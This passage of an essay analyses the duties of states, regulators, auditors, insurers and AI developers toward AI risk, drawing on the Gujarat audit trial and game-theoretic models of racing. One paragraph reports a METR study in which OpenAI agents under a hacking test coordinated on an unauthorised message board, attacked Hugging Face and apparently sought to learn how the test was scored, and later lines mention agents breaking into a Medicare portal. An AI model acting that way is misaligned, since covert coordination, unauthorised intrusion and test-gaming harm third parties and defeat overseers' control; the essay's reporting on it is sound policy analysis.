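The opinion supports a duty on host states to assess the dangers of AI, supervise their developers and consult the countries at risk. It does not oblige them to create a particular international body.

### Belić on indeterminate duties

A duty to create world institutions looks like an imperfect duty, and one objection is that this makes it too vague to bind any state. No authority divides up the work, so each government decides for itself how to comply.

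Belić (2018), in *On the State's Duty to Create a Just World Order*, replies that the objection assumes only an authority can coordinate people. Drawing on the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis, she argues that conventions can too. For Lewis, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that each person follows because they expect the others to. Hume's example is two men who row a boat in rhythm without having promised each other anything. Belić thinks that people without a government could have coordinated this way until one became possible, and that states can do the same.

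Belić calls international customary law a global "governing convention" because it settles how rules that bind all states come into being. States therefore already have a way to make common rules even though no authority stands above them, which answers part of the objection.

She then argues that states aren't morally bound to follow a convention merely because it exists, since it can be useless or unjust. She proposes a principle of salience to identify the practices that enable states to do what justice requires, and these practices determine each state's duty. If states then fail to coordinate, she thinks they violate that duty, and that the lack of a world government doesn't excuse them. She claims only that conventions can coordinate states on the way to a more centralised order, not that they make authorities unnecessary.

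For AI, a state could reasonably start with independent testing of powerful models and reporting of serious incidents. Both appear in the declaration that France led in November 2026 and in a call from Finland and Norway two months earlier.

However, both rowers want the boat to move. A convention holds up well when nobody gains by breaking it, but a state may gain a great deal by letting its own developers skip tests while others pay for them. Conventions can define each state's part, which answers the charge of vagueness, but they do less to assure states that the others will do theirs. Also, a customary rule normally does not bind a state that has persistently objected to it since the rule began to form. Belić wants us to focus less on consent, but a government in Washington that objects early enough could keep its legal freedom even if it loses the moral argument.

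### What host states owe

The state that hosts a developer owes the most. Its inspectors can enter the developer's offices, and its courts can order the company to stop. Due diligence applies to it directly because the risk comes from its territory, and it also gains tax revenue and power from the industry. It ought to enforce safety rules at home, warn other countries about dangers and negotiate in good faith about common rules. It can do the first two without anyone else's agreement, though what rivals do may affect how much it can restrain its industry without falling too far behind.

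The United States has the power, as it showed when it made Anthropic suspend its models in June. But it has opposed international control and relied on a voluntary code of conduct for the industry at home. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

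A state that dislikes global bodies can still meet its duties through strong domestic law and agreements with particular countries. The United States can't use this argument to defend its position while compliance at home is voluntary.

Congress could change that. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and argues for much stronger AI rules, says the Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the November elections. An ordinary bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past delaying tactics, and he thinks an AI bill could probably get them. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

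Wiblin expects large majorities to support some narrower measures, such as protecting models from theft and tightening controls on chip exports to China. He is less sure about compulsory incident reporting. Congress could use a spending bill that the president can't easily veto to fund the federal body that would probably regulate AI. It could also question company staff under oath.

International law treats a state as one party and doesn't accept its internal law as a reason for breaking an obligation, so a presidential veto would not excuse the United States. Morally, it also makes sense to judge officials separately from the state. If the president vetoes a good bill, the state has failed, but a senator who voted for it has done her part.

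China is also a host state, and its diplomats take the opposite position. At the Security Council they called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews. Ambassador Fu Cong accused certain major powers of trying to keep their technological superiority through monopoly. China sounds more like a state that accepts a duty to cooperate, but supporting global rules commits it to little while the United States is blocking them. A better test would be whether China lets foreign inspectors examine its developers.

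On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two governments had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. A working channel would help each government meet its duty to warn the other, but it would help other countries only if the two governments passed the warnings on.

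### What other states owe

Some powerful states host no leading developer but control things that developers need. A Dutch company makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and Europe has hundreds of millions of customers. These states have a duty to reduce the risk because they are able to and because they must protect their own people, even though they did not create most of it. They can attach conditions to what they control. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the French-led declaration before they can enter a market. The European Union and several American states already have AI statutes.

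A state can also become a partial host. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is building very large data centres for American companies. If a dangerous model runs there, the Emirates can switch off the power. It should therefore owe due diligence for what happens there, even though the developer is in California.

Most states only bear the risk. They still have to protect their own people, for example by securing hospitals and power grids, but many can do little. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a Romanian report from the time of the Bridgetown summit, cites a UN official's figures that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. If "ought implies can", Barbados owes much less than Germany, and richer states have a reason to help with what Barbados can't do for itself.

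Poor states do have some duties that require few resources, such as reporting incidents, voting for sensible rules and refusing to shelter developers who want to escape inspection. The last duty may become harder to keep, because a company looking for weak rules could offer investment that a small country badly needs. It would be unfair to ask such countries to refuse the money and get nothing in return. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of computing power. Access to these pools could be part of a fair bargain over inspection.

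### Which of the 2026 initiatives bind anyone

A state can bind itself without signing a treaty. In 1974, in cases brought by Australia and New Zealand, the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The statements were specific, and the court found that France had intended to be bound by them. The diplomatic texts of 2026 fall well short of that standard.

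On 21 September the Finnish and Norwegian leaders published a call for control of frontier AI, signed by 20 national governments and the European Commission. By November, 32 states had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The boldest request in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is only that UN members "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The signatories could hold a few meetings, decide against creating it and still have done what they asked for.

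The French-led declaration, the Paris call, dates from 9 November (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). It covers a common approach to managing risk, the responsibilities of everyone involved in AI, and early warnings of serious incidents. Its commitments for companies are more concrete. Firms including OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some independent testing of their models and to shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed at its launch. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

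The declaration is explicitly non-binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". He is right that it provides no enforcement, but the signatories have still made a promise. A company that signed and then refused all outside testing would wrong the people who relied on its word, even if no court could act.

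Other statements are looser. At Bridgetown, Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, but the summit did not aim to produce a treaty. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* to "explore collaboration" in several "potential areas", an undertaking that would be almost impossible to break.

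A UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI, calls for wider access for developing countries, and leaves out military uses, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider it in December, but even if it passes, it will only make recommendations. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, but any binding rule it proposed would face the American veto.

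The next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments, companies and researchers, meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis are leading the preparations. They have to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings would feed into a review of the UN's digital policy that September. States can use the forum to fulfil their duty to cooperate, but attending is not enough.

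The binding duties are therefore the older ones, but non-binding texts can affect what they require. In its climate opinion, the International Court accepted that recommended standards and practices can help determine what due diligence requires. If most governments come to treat independent testing as normal, a host state that doesn't require it will find it harder to argue that it took proper care. Similarly, a government that receives a shared warning and does nothing can't later claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

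## Duties of auditors and regulators

States carry out many of their duties through particular offices. If Australia's parliament passes an AI law in 2027, a regulator will have to apply it, and people with the right skills will have to test the models. The regulator and the testers will both have institutional duties.

### What an office adds and takes away

Michael Hardimon, in *Role Obligations* (1994), defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role and is set by the role's purpose. A judge must hear both sides because courts exist to settle disputes fairly, and anyone who becomes a judge takes on this duty without a separate promise. Hardimon adds that a role creates such obligations only if people could accept the role on reflection, which would exclude the role of a secret policeman in a dictatorship.

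A. John Simmons replies in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996) that an institution's rules have no moral force of their own. If an official has a moral duty to follow them, that duty must come from something else, such as her consent or the good the institution does. The two views imply the same duties in ordinary cases, since regulators accept their jobs freely and the public relies on them. They can differ when the rules don't cover a case. On Hardimon's view, an official's duties then depend on what the office is for, so an official in charge of AI safety has some reason to act on a danger that the law overlooked. Simmons would base her duties on what she agreed to and who depends on her.

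Offices also limit what their holders may do. A private person may do whatever the law does not forbid, but a public authority generally needs legal permission to act. If a regulator fined OpenAI for something no law prohibited, it would wrong the company even if the company had behaved badly. Kant's argument that public law should replace private judgement helps to explain why, since officials who act outside their powers rely only on private judgement.

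Auditors also have to be impartial, which limits what they can do. If an auditor advises a company on how to fix a safety problem and later certifies the result, she is checking her own work.

### Seeking powers the office lacks

Suppose a safety agency has the legal power to request documents from an AI company but not to enter its offices, and the agency's staff come to believe that the documents hide a serious danger. Do they have a duty to seek the power to enter?

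Regulators probably know better than anyone where the law fails. The public may also assume that the agency is dealing with the problem, and so do nothing else about it. But an agency that asks for more power has a conflict of interest, since officials tend to gain staff and money when their mandate grows. The legislature may also have withheld the power on purpose.

Two American cases show how differently agencies can respond to a gap in regulation. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration claimed that it already had the authority to regulate cigarettes as drug-delivery devices. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it that authority, and Congress did so only in 2009. In 1998 the federal commission that supervises futures trading, then chaired by Brooksley Born, took the more modest step of asking, in a published paper, whether privately traded derivatives needed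 more regulation. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve objected even to the question, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts. Privately traded derivatives later played a large part in the financial crisis of 2008.

Born's approach is the better model, even though she failed. A regulator has a duty to tell the legislature frankly about dangers the regulator lacks the power to address, but officials do not have to campaign. The legislature decides what to do about those dangers. This second-order duty is much more definite than a company's duty to "support regulation" because we know who has to report and to whom.

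A private auditor has a weaker claim than a regulator to speak for the public and a more obvious financial interest, since laws that require audits bring it business. That is a reason to discount its lobbying, but hardly to forbid it. The auditor's firmer duty comes from people's trust in its signature. It has to state plainly what it could not examine, and it should refuse to sign if it saw too little to judge.

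### What an auditor controls

A company decides whether to give an auditor access, unless a law gives her a right to it. The auditor controls the evidence-gathering, the finding and, unless her contract lets the client edit it, the report. A regulator, court or customer then decides whether to act on the report.

Auditors can owe the public honest measurement but not enforcement. Even honest measurement is hard to get if the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor.

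### The Gujarat trial

The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its pollution. The rules were strict on paper. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for false reports.

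Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe how badly third-party audits of polluting plants worked in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements alone should have cost at most plants, so some auditors presumably skipped some of them. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely looked at them. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up, and lost.

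The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, 233 plants received the new system and 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
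- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Independent technical agencies repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, which suggests that the terms of the work made the difference.

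Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues note that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Better auditing therefore reduced pollution partly because the regulator could punish polluters.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed, although some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment. Random assignment may be the most important part, but a government that adopts it without the repeated measurements may not get the same results.

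For AI, the trial supports making developers pay for audits through a compulsory levy, while a public body chooses the auditors and sets their fees. American nuclear power already works roughly this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the industry. It stations its own inspectors at every plant, gives the plants no say in who they are, and reassigns them after some years.

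Copying the Gujarat system exactly would be difficult. Only a few companies develop frontier models and only a few organisations can test them, so random assignment would have few possible pairings. Repeating a measurement is also harder. An inspector can return to the same pipe two weeks later, but a company may have altered its model by then. Hadfield (2026) notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that an outside tester can't easily tell whether this has happened. Developers would need to keep an unchanged copy of each tested model for a second team to examine.

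California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, proposed a public register of AI auditors through which people could report misconduct. The register would help identify bad auditors, but the risk of losing their certificates did not stop Gujarat's auditors from filing false reports.

### How evaluators get into AI companies

Most outside evaluation of frontier AI still depends on the developer's permission. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies.

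The best-known investigation of 2026 was by METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do. In August it published a study of the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July, during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored, more than stealing the answers.

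No outsider could have worked this out from Hugging Face's side alone, because OpenAI held the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting METR study them. But the investigation came after the damage, and a company with more to hide could have refused to allow it.

METR has generally turned down payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator still depends on developers for access to their models. A developer that dislikes a harsh report can give its next model to a different evaluator. A legal right of access would therefore protect an AI evaluator more than a central pool of money would.

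The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would at least make access continuous. They could see how a decision was made as well as the model that resulted, but they might become too friendly with the staff they sit beside. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are mildly encouraging, because the same auditors became more honest when their incentives changed. Evaluators would be more likely to stay independent if they rotated between companies, answered to a public body and could not take a job with a developer soon afterwards.

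### What regulators can do so far

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator stronger powers over frontier developers than any other law now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models and to test the models itself or through independent experts. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

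The EU AI Act covers companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

American states require less. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register from November 2026. The act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation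 and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, and fines of this size are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

How a law defines an incident matters as much as its penalties. California generally counts an incident as critical only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a developer would probably not have to report a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal.

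A regulator with weak powers can still report what it cannot do, but one with strong powers has less excuse for not using them. The Commission fails in its duty if it has reason to suspect that a model is dangerous and never uses its right to test the model, even if it received every document it requested on time. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant and cut off its electricity, but these powers achieved little while nobody read the audits.

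### People outside the regulator's territory

A regulator works for a particular public, which pays for it and can usually vote out the government that appoints its head. It would be odd if the European Commission owed Australians as much testing as it owes Europeans. But a regulator is also part of a state that must take care not to let serious harm cross its borders, and it is often the only body able to take that care with developers on the state's territory.

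This duty can extend further when people in other countries rely on a regulator's judgement. Other countries' aviation authorities traditionally trusted the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify American aircraft. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two of these aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the aircraft. The aircraft kept flying, and after the second crash China and the EU grounded it before the FAA did. The FAA had let people abroad depend on its judgement, so it owed them an honest assessment and a prompt warning when it had doubts.

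Something similar could happen with AI, since few countries can test a frontier model themselves and many will rely on regulators in Brussels or London. If the Commission withdrew a model from Europe because it helped people make biological weapons, it should tell other governments why, in confidence if necessary. If the law gives a regulator any say over exports, it should also not let a developer sell abroad a model it considers too dangerous for its own people. It doesn't have to test every foreign use of a model, and it has no authority to inspect companies in other countries without permission.

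### Rules that bind only part of the supply chain

Regulators must also decide which companies to bind. A hospital's AI system may come from a small firm that adapted a much larger company's general-purpose model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that putting the safety rule on the small firm can make the final product less safe, even though that firm knows how the hospital will use the system.

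In the simplest version of their model, the developer first brings the technology to a safety level *g*, and the specialist firm then raises it to a final level *s*. Safer products earn more, so revenue equals *s*. Each firm's cost is the square of what it adds. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are:

- developer: *s*/2 − *g*²
- specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

Without regulation, each firm does best by adding 0.25. Final safety is 0.5 and each earns 0.1875.

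Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.4, which is below the product's current level of 0.5. The developer can now contribute nothing to safety and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The developer's profit rises to 0.2, while the specialist's falls to 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market. Final safety drops to 0.4. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires however the two firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

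Binding both firms can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, final safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than it did without any rule. A promise alone could not have achieved this, because once the developer had invested its 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain by cooperating but one can gain more by not cooperating when the other does. A binding rule removes that temptation, which gives some companies a commercial reason to ask for regulation.

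The model assumes that customers pay for safety and that nobody can evade the rule, and it leaves out harm to strangers. A developer's customers may pay very little to protect people in another country. The model is better evidence that a badly placed rule can do damage than that a well-placed one will recover its cost. Laufer and colleagues also simulate a version in which firms invest in performance as well as safety. In one example with three specialist firms, a rule that applied only to the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

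A regulator whose mandate covers only hospitals and their suppliers has a reason to tell the legislature that developers need a legal duty of their own. Developers have a moral duty in the meantime, and a new rule for their customers doesn't entitle them to take less care.

### Registration and licensed private regulators

Governments may lack the knowledge to regulate AI well by themselves. Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks they should begin by finding out what models exist. She and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers register their most advanced models with a national office and tell it, in confidence, how they trained and tested each model and what risks they know of. Developers would not have to meet any safety standard to register.

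Under a registration system, commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model. This gives thousands of companies a reason to check compliance, and it also affects foreign developers who want to sell in the country. If a serious danger were discovered, the government could suspend a model's registration, and its buyers would have to stop using it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were still in testing and had no buyers to check their registration, so the system would also need to cover internal use.

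Hadfield also wants AI agents to carry a registered identity linked to a responsible person or company. This would help someone who signed a contract with an agent and needs to know whom to sue. It would help less against an agent that breaks into computer systems, unless websites turned away every agent without a registered identity.

Hadfield's most ambitious proposal would give part of the regulator's work to private companies. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) suggests that governments set the results they want and license several private regulators to achieve them. For instance, a government might require that a model not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. The private regulators would work out how to test this. Each developer would have to hire one of them and follow its rules, and the government could revoke the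 licence of any private regulator that failed to achieve the required results. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI at the time, so both had ties to companies that such a system would regulate.

Private regulators could pay for expertise and research that governments struggle to afford. Hadfield and Clark also expect them to operate in several countries, licensed by each. A small state that couldn't build its own testing agency could license a private regulator that already operates elsewhere.

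Developers may choose the most lenient regulator, as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. Hadfield replies that a private regulator loses all its business if it loses its licence. That threat works well when governments can measure results often, as with accidents involving self-driving cars, but badly for rare disasters. If no client of a private regulator has yet caused a catastrophe, the regulator may be careful or merely lucky, so the government has to judge its methods. Hadfield accepts that the system depends entirely on the government's ability to supervise the private regulators. Even after delegating tasks, the government therefore keeps the duty to make sure they are done properly.

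### Private governance that developers can decline

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version. A developer could choose a licensed private body, which would set safety standards and audit the company once a year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model could no longer sue the developer for damages, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would similarly have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, giving certified developers a defence against some lawsuits.

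To discourage lenient private regulators, Ball proposes that if the government revokes a private body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its legal protection. Each developer then has a reason to avoid a body that lets its other clients misbehave. But the more developers a body certifies, the more disruption a revocation would cause, so the government might hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that certified half the industry.

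A voluntary system also leaves out any developer that prefers to risk lawsuits. And the people who lose the right to sue have no say in the bargain. An American law might bar an Australian injured by someone's misuse of an American model from suing in American courts, in exchange for audits she knew nothing about. Ball would keep developers liable when their own models escape from a test and do harm, so the bargain would not have protected OpenAI in the Medicare case.

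### Insurers

Insurers already encourage care by inspecting factories, requiring fire alarms and charging careless customers more. But insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the first effect outweighs the second. He recommends compulsory insurance, but he works for a company that underwrites AI risks and may benefit from such a requirement.

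He warns that a careless mandate would achieve little. If the law required many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and learn about the risks only as claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes that insurers normally exclude. They could not buy this insurance from their own subsidiaries. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell such policies, so he wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. If they didn't, the government could make the insurance industry set up a joint insurer.

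Trout draws partly on the example of nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts each station's premium according to what it finds. It also has little competition, which Trout considers an advantage. If an insurer with rivals pays for safety research, those rivals may offer lower prices to the customers it made safer, whereas a single insurer keeps the benefit. Hadfield and Ball, by contrast, want private regulators to compete so that they invent better methods. These aims conflict, and a government could reasonably prefer a single insurer for catastrophes and several competing testers.

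Nobody has enough experience of AI disasters to price the risk accurately. Trout concedes this but notes that an insurer can still refuse to cover a developer that lacks certain safeguards, or charge the developer more as its operations grow. A more basic problem is that an insurer has a reason to prevent only the losses it might have to pay for. A $50 billion disaster would cost it no more than one that reached the policy limit, and harm to people abroad who cannot bring a claim would cost it nothing.

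## How competition changes what each party owes

A company that pays for insurance, accepts outside testing or slows its training takes on expenses and delays that a rival can avoid. Hobbes excused people from following rules that nobody else followed if following them alone would ruin them. Companies and governments often excuse themselves more broadly, thinking they owe nothing because they expect their rivals to cheat. A small numerical example shows when a rival's conduct changes what a party can be expected to do.

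### Penalties and trust

Two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back a dangerous model until it is safe or to race ahead. Each number measures how good an outcome is for one developer.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone don't solve it, because a company that believed its rival's promise would still do better by racing.

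Now suppose an enforcement system catches a racing company with probability *q* and fines it *F*, so the average fine for racing is *qF*. If its rival holds back, the company gets 4 − *qF* by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the company gets 1 − *qF* by racing and 0 by holding back. In both cases, holding back is better once *qF* exceeds 1. If inspectors catch one racer in four, *F* must exceed 4, but if they catch every racer, a fine just above 1 is enough.

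Fines for AI companies are far too small by this standard. If a company gains $100 million by breaking a rule and has a one in four chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $400 million to deter it. New York's RAISE Act allows at most $3 million for a repeat violation.

The table becomes an assurance problem if racing alone brings only 2, perhaps because the company would be blamed for any accident, and the other payoffs stay the same. A now prefers to hold back if B does, since 3 is more than 2, and to race if B races, since 1 is more than 0. A needs no threat of a penalty to hold back if it trusts B enough to do the same. If B holds back with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better once *p* exceeds one half.

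In an assurance problem, a company can do a lot by itself to make others trust it, for example by letting outsiders examine its safety work. A company that keeps this work secret is partly to blame if others distrust it. In a prisoner's dilemma, openness helps inspectors, but someone still has to penalize racing.

It is hard to tell whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust, and the other four correspond to numbers in the table: a large shared gain from cooperation (the 3), a small loss for a company whose restraint nobody returns (the 0), a small gain from exploiting others' restraint (the 4), and a heavy shared loss when everyone defects (the 1). The paper, whose three authors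 all worked at OpenAI at the time, also points out that being first may not be a great advantage, since later companies can learn from the leader's research. If so, some developers may face an assurance problem while believing they are in a prisoner's dilemma. They also have a reason to describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, because that excuses more of their conduct.

### A pledge that binds only if both sign

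Suppose A and B can each sign a pledge to accept inspections and a fine large enough to deter racing, and the pledge takes effect only if both sign. If B refuses, A's signature changes nothing, so A races and gets 1 as before. If both sign, both hold back and each gets 3. As long as both would otherwise race, signing never leaves A worse off. Rivalry therefore does not excuse A for refusing to sign, even if it excuses A for racing.

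A company may still refuse because it expects to win. If A were so far ahead that it would get 3.5 from a race, it would do worse by signing. Its refusal might make commercial sense, but A could no longer claim that competition was forcing it to race.

In practice, someone must pay to build the enforcement. If it costs each company *c*, signing is still worthwhile as long as 3 − *c* is more than 1. The pledge can divide later costs between the signatories, but someone has to develop the tests and draft the rules before anyone can sign, and each company would prefer the other to do it.

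Verification may also fail. If inspectors miss so much that *qF* is below 1, B can sign and then race in secret, leaving A with 0 instead of 1. A may reasonably refuse to sign a rule that nobody can check, but this does not excuse A from helping to make it checkable. A right to withdraw when there is good evidence of cheating would also limit A's losses.

A third company, C, may decline to sign and overtake both signatories. The signatories could make their pledge depend on C signing too, but then C could block the rule by refusing. Or they could agree to hold back only until C comes within a certain distance of them, which protects them but makes the rule useless just when C becomes dangerous.

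### What one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare one company's restraint with a common rule. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Faster companies are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake.

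A company accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total danger by enough. With *N* companies, the minimum reduction is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, the minimum is about 8.3%. Under a rule that binds all three, the minimum is *r*, or 0.25%, because no company gains a lead by moving faster and the industry takes all of the danger into account.

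When all three companies race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule that is best for the three together, each almost halts this research, spending 0.06%, the period lasts 69 months, and the probability falls to 6%. If one company adopts the 0.06% share alone, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. Acting alone therefore achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would.

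A fall from 75% to 57% would still be enormous, so a company that believed this model could not call its own restraint pointless. But by the model's formula for the prize, restraint would cut the company's chance of winning from one in three to little more than 1%. This gives the company a serious excuse for not halting alone and a strong reason to support a common rule. Even a modest rule would help. The best rule that delays the companies by no more than 12 months reduces the probability to 47%.

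Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. If every company in the model raises the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%, because the companies partly offset the extra safety by racing faster.

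These figures are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose *κ* so that the companies would spend 50% on capability research. The model is therefore not evidence that competition makes real companies race this hard. If the starting probability is 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The companies in the model also choose their shares only once, so they cannot respond to one another over time.

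In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people respond to competition. They paired up participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more money right away. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money but could lose everything in a setback. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

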